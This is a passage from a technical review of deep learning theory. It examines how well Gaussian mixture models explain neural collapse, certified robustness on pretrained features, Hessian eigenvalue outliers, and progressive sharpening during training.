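Kothapalli and Tirer then tried a newer kernel that adapts to the training data. When the classes were far apart, its features were more collapsed than the random network's, and it followed a real network with 500 hidden neurons reasonably closely. The kernel failed on a second dataset, whose classes had means of −2 and +2 in every coordinate and a standard deviation of 2. At 64 and 128 dimensions, the real network's ratio was almost twice the kernel's prediction.

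Kothapalli and Tirer's description of these classes as overlapping and not linearly separable is true only in low dimensions. The means differ in every coordinate, so ‖μ‖/σ equals √d. In 64 dimensions it is 8, and the best linear classifier makes less than one error in a trillion. The kernel therefore failed on an easy problem, and overlap between the classes can't explain the failure. Kothapalli and Tirer also found that in higher dimensions the inputs could be more collapsed than the features, so a low ratio in the features is hard to interpret without the same measurement on the inputs.

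Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analysed a network whose features do adapt. Its first layer is infinitely wide, its second layer has ordinary width and supplies the features, and its last layer is linear. They proved that the features of each class nearly coincide wherever both the training loss and its gradient are small. A small loss means the output is close to the label, and the penalty on large weights removes any part of the features that doesn't affect the output, so what remains depends only on the label. They also proved that gradient descent with tiny steps and a little added noise reaches such points.

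The proof assumes little about the inputs, mainly that they are bounded and that some coordinate is nonzero and different for every example. It doesn't require the classes to form clusters. In a test on MNIST, Wu and Mondelli grouped the digits into three classes by their remainder after division by 3, so one class contained 0, 3, 6 and 9. The features still largely collapsed.

The test error depends more on the data. Wu and Mondelli proved that if the inputs are bounded and a gap separates each class from the rest, a two-stage version of training gives both collapse and a test error that shrinks roughly as log n/√n, where n is now the total number of training examples. Gaussian classes always overlap a little, so the theorem doesn't cover the mixtures that Hong and Ling studied.

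### Collapse without class means

A deep network can collapse even if the classes have the same mean. Cohen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Gaussian clones of two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and horses. They drew 5,000 greyscale samples per class, with 1,024 pixels each, and trained a ResNet18 to tell the classes apart, first with the real class means and then with both means set to zero. The network reached 99.9% test accuracy both times, and the measures of collapse converged in much the same way.

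When every class has zero mean, the classes differ only in covariance, so a linear classifier on the pixels would do badly. A nonlinear layer can turn a difference in covariance into a difference in means. If the variance along some direction u is 1 in one class and 4 in the other, the feature (u·x)² averages 1 in the first class and 4 in the second. Later layers can combine many such features until the classes are far apart.

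Depth matters here too, because with 5,000 samples per class in 1,024 dimensions, Hong and Ling's theorem rules out collapse for a two-layer network of any width. The experiment covers only one pair of classes and one deep architecture, but it shows that collapse doesn't require inputs that look like images or cluster around different means. A researcher who observes neural collapse therefore can't infer that the network has learned shapes, or that a Gaussian mixture with separate means would describe the pixels.

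### Pretrained encoders

More recent work uses features from large pretrained networks. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) wanted to guarantee that small changes to an image can't alter its predicted class. They fitted one Gaussian per class to an encoder's features and classified images with the resulting quadratic rule. On CIFAR-10, the rule classified 90.1% of images correctly. For 84.5% of images, the prediction was both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change of length up to 0.25.

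The guarantee assumes that the features follow the fitted mixture. If their true distribution differs from it by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε, the proportion of images with a correct and guaranteed prediction can fall by up to √(ε/2). This possible fall grows with the number of features. Misjudging the variance of one Gaussian feature by 20% produces a divergence of about 0.01. Making the same mistake in 128 independent features raises the divergence to about 1.3, and the proportion could then fall by up to 80 percentage points.

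Emmanouilidis and colleagues obtained these features by training new layers on top of a pretrained network, FARE-4, which they kept fixed. FARE-4 is an image encoder based on OpenAI's CLIP and trained to resist adversarial changes. The new layers produced 128 features and were trained to separate the classes and make each class isotropic. For ImageNet, the researchers also penalized the difference between each class's features and samples from a Gaussian. They list the need for this extra training as a limitation.

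Emmanouilidis and colleagues checked the result with Mardia's test, which compares the skewness and kurtosis of a set of vectors with those of a Gaussian. They report that every class passed on both datasets, with average scores of 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet, but they do not explain what the scores measure. If the scores are p-values, they fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 and are evidence against Gaussian features. The test is also demanding here, because 128 features have 357,760 distinct third-order moments, while ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

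Even if the features passed, the experiment would show only that added layers can make features nearly Gaussian when training rewards it. Evidence about ordinary networks would have to come from features that were not trained to be Gaussian. One could fit a Gaussian to each class of these features, train one final layer on the real features and another on samples from the Gaussians, and compare the two layers' errors on new photographs.

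## Does training on Gaussian mixtures reproduce the loss curvature seen on images?

In image classifiers, the loss curves strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Gaussian mixtures reproduce this pattern because clusters in the data are enough to cause it. They are less reliable for predicting how curvature grows during training. That growth nearly disappears, even on real images, when the classes are far enough apart.

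### The Hessian and its outliers

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the weights:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂w_i ∂w_j

The eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a million eigenvalues, most of them close to zero.

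Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, described the typical pattern for a network trained on C classes. To explain it, Papyan computed the gradient that each image would give under every possible label, then grouped these gradients by true class and assumed label. Ten classes give 100 groups. Removing one component of the gradients at a time made the matching part of the pattern disappear:

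| Part of the spectrum | Eigenvalues with ten classes | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated eigenvalue, the largest | 1 | Overall average gradient |
| Next largest | 9 | Differences between the averages of the true classes |
| "Mini-bulk" | 90 | Differences between assumed labels within a true class |
| Main bulk, mostly near zero | All the others | Differences between images in the same group |

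Eigenvalues that stand apart from the main bulk are called outliers. Papyan recounts that in 2017 Sagun and others studied small networks, trained on either a Gaussian mixture or MNIST, and often found as many outliers as classes. Papyan later saw the same patterns in state-of-the-art image classifiers.

### How class means produce outliers

A linear softmax classifier has one weight vector w_c per class and gives class c the probability π_c = exp(w_c·x) / Σ_a exp(w_a·x). With the usual cross-entropy loss, the block of the Hessian for the weights of classes b and c is

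H_bc = E[π_b(δ_bc − π_c) x xᵀ]

where δ_bc is 1 if b = c and 0 otherwise. Take k equally common classes whose means are perpendicular and have length 1, with so little noise that every input practically equals its class mean. Suppose the classifier gives probability p to the correct class and q = (1 − p)/(k − 1) to each of the others.

The loss then curves only when the weights change along one of the k class means. Along each mean there are k − 1 independent ways to change the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score has no effect. The Hessian therefore has k(k − 1) nonzero eigenvalues, however many dimensions the inputs have. Solving for them gives

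- k eigenvalues equal to pq, one for each class
- k(k − 2) eigenvalues equal to q/k

With ten classes and zero weights, all 90 eigenvalues equal 0.01. When p reaches 0.5, ten of them have risen to 0.028 and the other 80 have fallen to 0.0056. This is close to Papyan's pattern of ten large eigenvalues and a mini-bulk of 90, although the example is too symmetric to have a single largest eigenvalue. Isotropic noise adds a little curvature in every direction, which produces the main bulk.

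In a deep network, the gradient of a class's score with respect to the weights takes the place of the input x. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured these gradients for several architectures and datasets. The gradients of one class's score were similar across images, and the gradients of different classes' scores were nearly perpendicular. They then replaced the gradients with random vectors, each made of a cluster centre plus independent Gaussian noise. The Hessian of this random model also had a bulk of eigenvalues and about one outlier per class. With enough noise, the bulk widens until it covers the outliers.

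Other measurements support this explanation. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) found that gradients varied much less within clusters than between them, across various datasets and networks. The cluster centres alone approximated the top outliers well. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) also found clustered gradients in two-layer networks before training.

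The argument works less well for a linear classifier on raw pixels. At zero weights, every block of its Hessian is proportional to the average of x xᵀ, where x is the vector of pixel values. For photographs, the eigenvalues of this average have no clear gap, and the most curved directions would be broad patterns of light and dark rather than differences between classes. An isotropic mixture is therefore a better model for the last layer of a trained network, where variation within classes has shrunk, than for the pixels.

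### When the outliers emerge

*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this picture for one-pass SGD. Its first model is a softmax classifier trained on k isotropic Gaussian clouds with linearly independent means. After a number of steps proportional to the dimension d, each class's weight vector lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of that class's Hessian block. If the means are also perpendicular and the classes equally common, the top eigenvector for class c points nearly along μ_c, and its eigenvalue is separated from the other k − 1 top eigenvalues. The proof requires low noise and a Hessian computed from at least a large constant times d fresh examples.

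In a two-layer ReLU network trained on the XOR mixture, each hidden neuron's block of the Hessian has two outlier eigenvalues, with eigenvectors along the directions μ and ν that define the four clouds. The block for the output weights starts with a single outlier, which exists only because ReLU outputs are never negative. During training, four outliers separate from the bulk, one per cloud, although there are only two classes. Outliers require clusters that the hidden layer responds to differently, but they don't require different class means in the input, since both classes here have mean zero.

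When SGD converged to a poor classifier that missed some of the clouds, fewer outliers emerged in the output layer, but the weights still aligned with them. Alignment therefore doesn't show that training has succeeded. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the number of clouds could instead use the number of outliers to decide when to stop training.

Two years later, the same four researchers removed the requirement of low noise for the softmax classifier. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, derived exact formulas for the bulk and the outliers at any fixed noise level and any fixed ratio n/d, where n is the number of examples used to compute the Hessian. For perpendicular means of equal length and zero weights, a class's block has outliers above the bulk only if

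‖μ‖²/σ² > k / √(n/d)

Below this threshold, random variation in the sample hides the class means. For a mixture with as many classes, training images and pixel values per image as CIFAR-10, the threshold is a ‖μ‖/σ of about 1.6.

At the start of training, the k outliers in a block are equal. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one of them then grows and the other k − 1 shrink, while the bulk at first stays the same. If the separation is just below the threshold, an outlier can appear during training. They proved this for a Hessian computed from new data, but the Hessian computed from the training data looked much the same in simulations in 20,000 dimensions.

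Outliers can also arise without any class structure. With random starting weights, the 2025 formulas allow additional outliers that point along those weights and are perpendicular to all the class means. Counting outliers in an untrained network can therefore be misleading, and Papyan's removal experiments are stronger evidence than the count alone. A mixture that matches the number and origin of the outliers may still get their sizes wrong. Both sets of proofs depend on isotropic Gaussian noise.

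### Counting all the possible classifiers

The Hessian describes the loss only near one setting of the weights. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, instead estimated how many of all possible settings give each error rate on the training set. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 so that the settings could be counted. A linear classifier for MNIST then has 2⁷⁸⁴ settings, too many to list, so they used a random walk that favours error rates it has rarely visited. This lets it also reach error rates that very few settings give.

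One study compared the MNIST digits 0 and 1 with several synthetic datasets. For random inputs, the resulting curve was bell-shaped and peaked at 50% error. For MNIST, it fell almost linearly on both sides of the peak. When one digit was more common than the other, the peak for MNIST moved away from 50%, while the peak for random inputs stayed in place.

Isotropic clouds reproduced the shift if they were far apart and the angle between their means, seen from the origin, was less than 90 degrees, as it generally is for MNIST digits. This is because a random weight vector usually gives both means scores of the same sign (about 78% of the time at an angle of 40 degrees), which puts nearly every input in the same class. If 30% of the examples are zeros, such a classifier's error is about 30% or 70%.

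Mele and colleagues also made two Gaussian clones of the MNIST digits, one with the full covariance of each class and one with isotropic noise. Class imbalance affected the peak in the same way in both. The peak's position depended mainly on the class means, and the shape of the noise seemed to make no difference.

This agreement is a weak test of the Gaussian model because the peak describes typical random classifiers, while training searches for very rare ones with low error. The shape of the noise matters a great deal for these rare classifiers, since the best linear classifier depends on the covariance. The result also gives no direct information about the Hessian, which doesn't exist for weights that can take only two values.

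### Sharpness that grows during training

Sharpness limits how large a learning rate gradient descent can use. If the loss has constant curvature s, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηs|. When s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends up farther from it.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reviews a 2021 finding by Jeremy Cohen and others about neural networks. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This rise is called progressive sharpening. The sharpness then hovers just above 2/η while the loss continues to fall. With a learning rate of 0.004, the threshold is 500.

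With SGD on small batches, the sharpness levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, which they call batch sharpness, settles at the 2/η threshold instead. Raising the learning rate after batch sharpness had reached 2/η made the loss jump, but raising it well before then did not.

They contrast batch sharpness with a measure of gradient noise that also settles at 2/η but for another reason:

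E[gᵀHg] / ‖∇L‖²

Here g is the gradient on a random batch and ∇L is the gradient on the whole training set. When the curvature is constant, one step of SGD changes the loss on average by

−η‖∇L‖² + (η²/2) E[gᵀHg]

The first term is the decrease in loss from following the gradient, and the second is the increase caused by curvature and noise. They cancel when the ratio above equals 2/η. The ratio can therefore reach 2/η at any sharpness, as long as the weights are jittering.

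To separate the two effects, Andreyev and Beneventano took 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved the ten classes apart until they were linearly separable. Progressive sharpening almost vanished, but the noise measure still settled at 2/η. When they lowered and then raised the learning rate, the noise measure moved to each new value of 2/η while the sharpness stayed the same.

The variation within each class of the altered images still came from photographs and was not Gaussian, so this experiment tests only the effect of separation. That variation was not enough to cause much sharpening once the classes were far apart. The experiment leaves open whether a network would sharpen on a Gaussian mixture whose classes overlap as much as those of CIFAR-10. Training on a Gaussian clone of CIFAR-10 would test this.

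The model's sharpness must also be able to increase during training. For any dataset, the Hessian of a linear classifier with the squared loss stays constant throughout training. In the softmax example with ten classes, the largest eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 0.028 and returns to 0.01 when p reaches 0.9. This resembles the rise and fall of sharpness that Fort and Ganguli set out to explain, but the eigenvalue has a fixed upper bound that doesn't depend on the learning rate. Hidden layers remove this bound. For example, a network that computes a·b·x, with one weight in each layer, fits the example x = 1, y = 1 perfectly whenever ab = 1. Under the loss ½(abx − y)², the sharpness at these solutions is a² + b², which can be any number from 2 upwards.

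Clusters and a classifier that responds to them are therefore nearly enough to produce outliers and SGD's alignment with those outliers. Sustained sharpening also requires hidden layers and, judging by the CIFAR-10 experiment, classes that are hard to separate. Theorists often assume well-separated clusters because this makes the outliers easier to analyse, but this assumption probably removes most of the sharpening.
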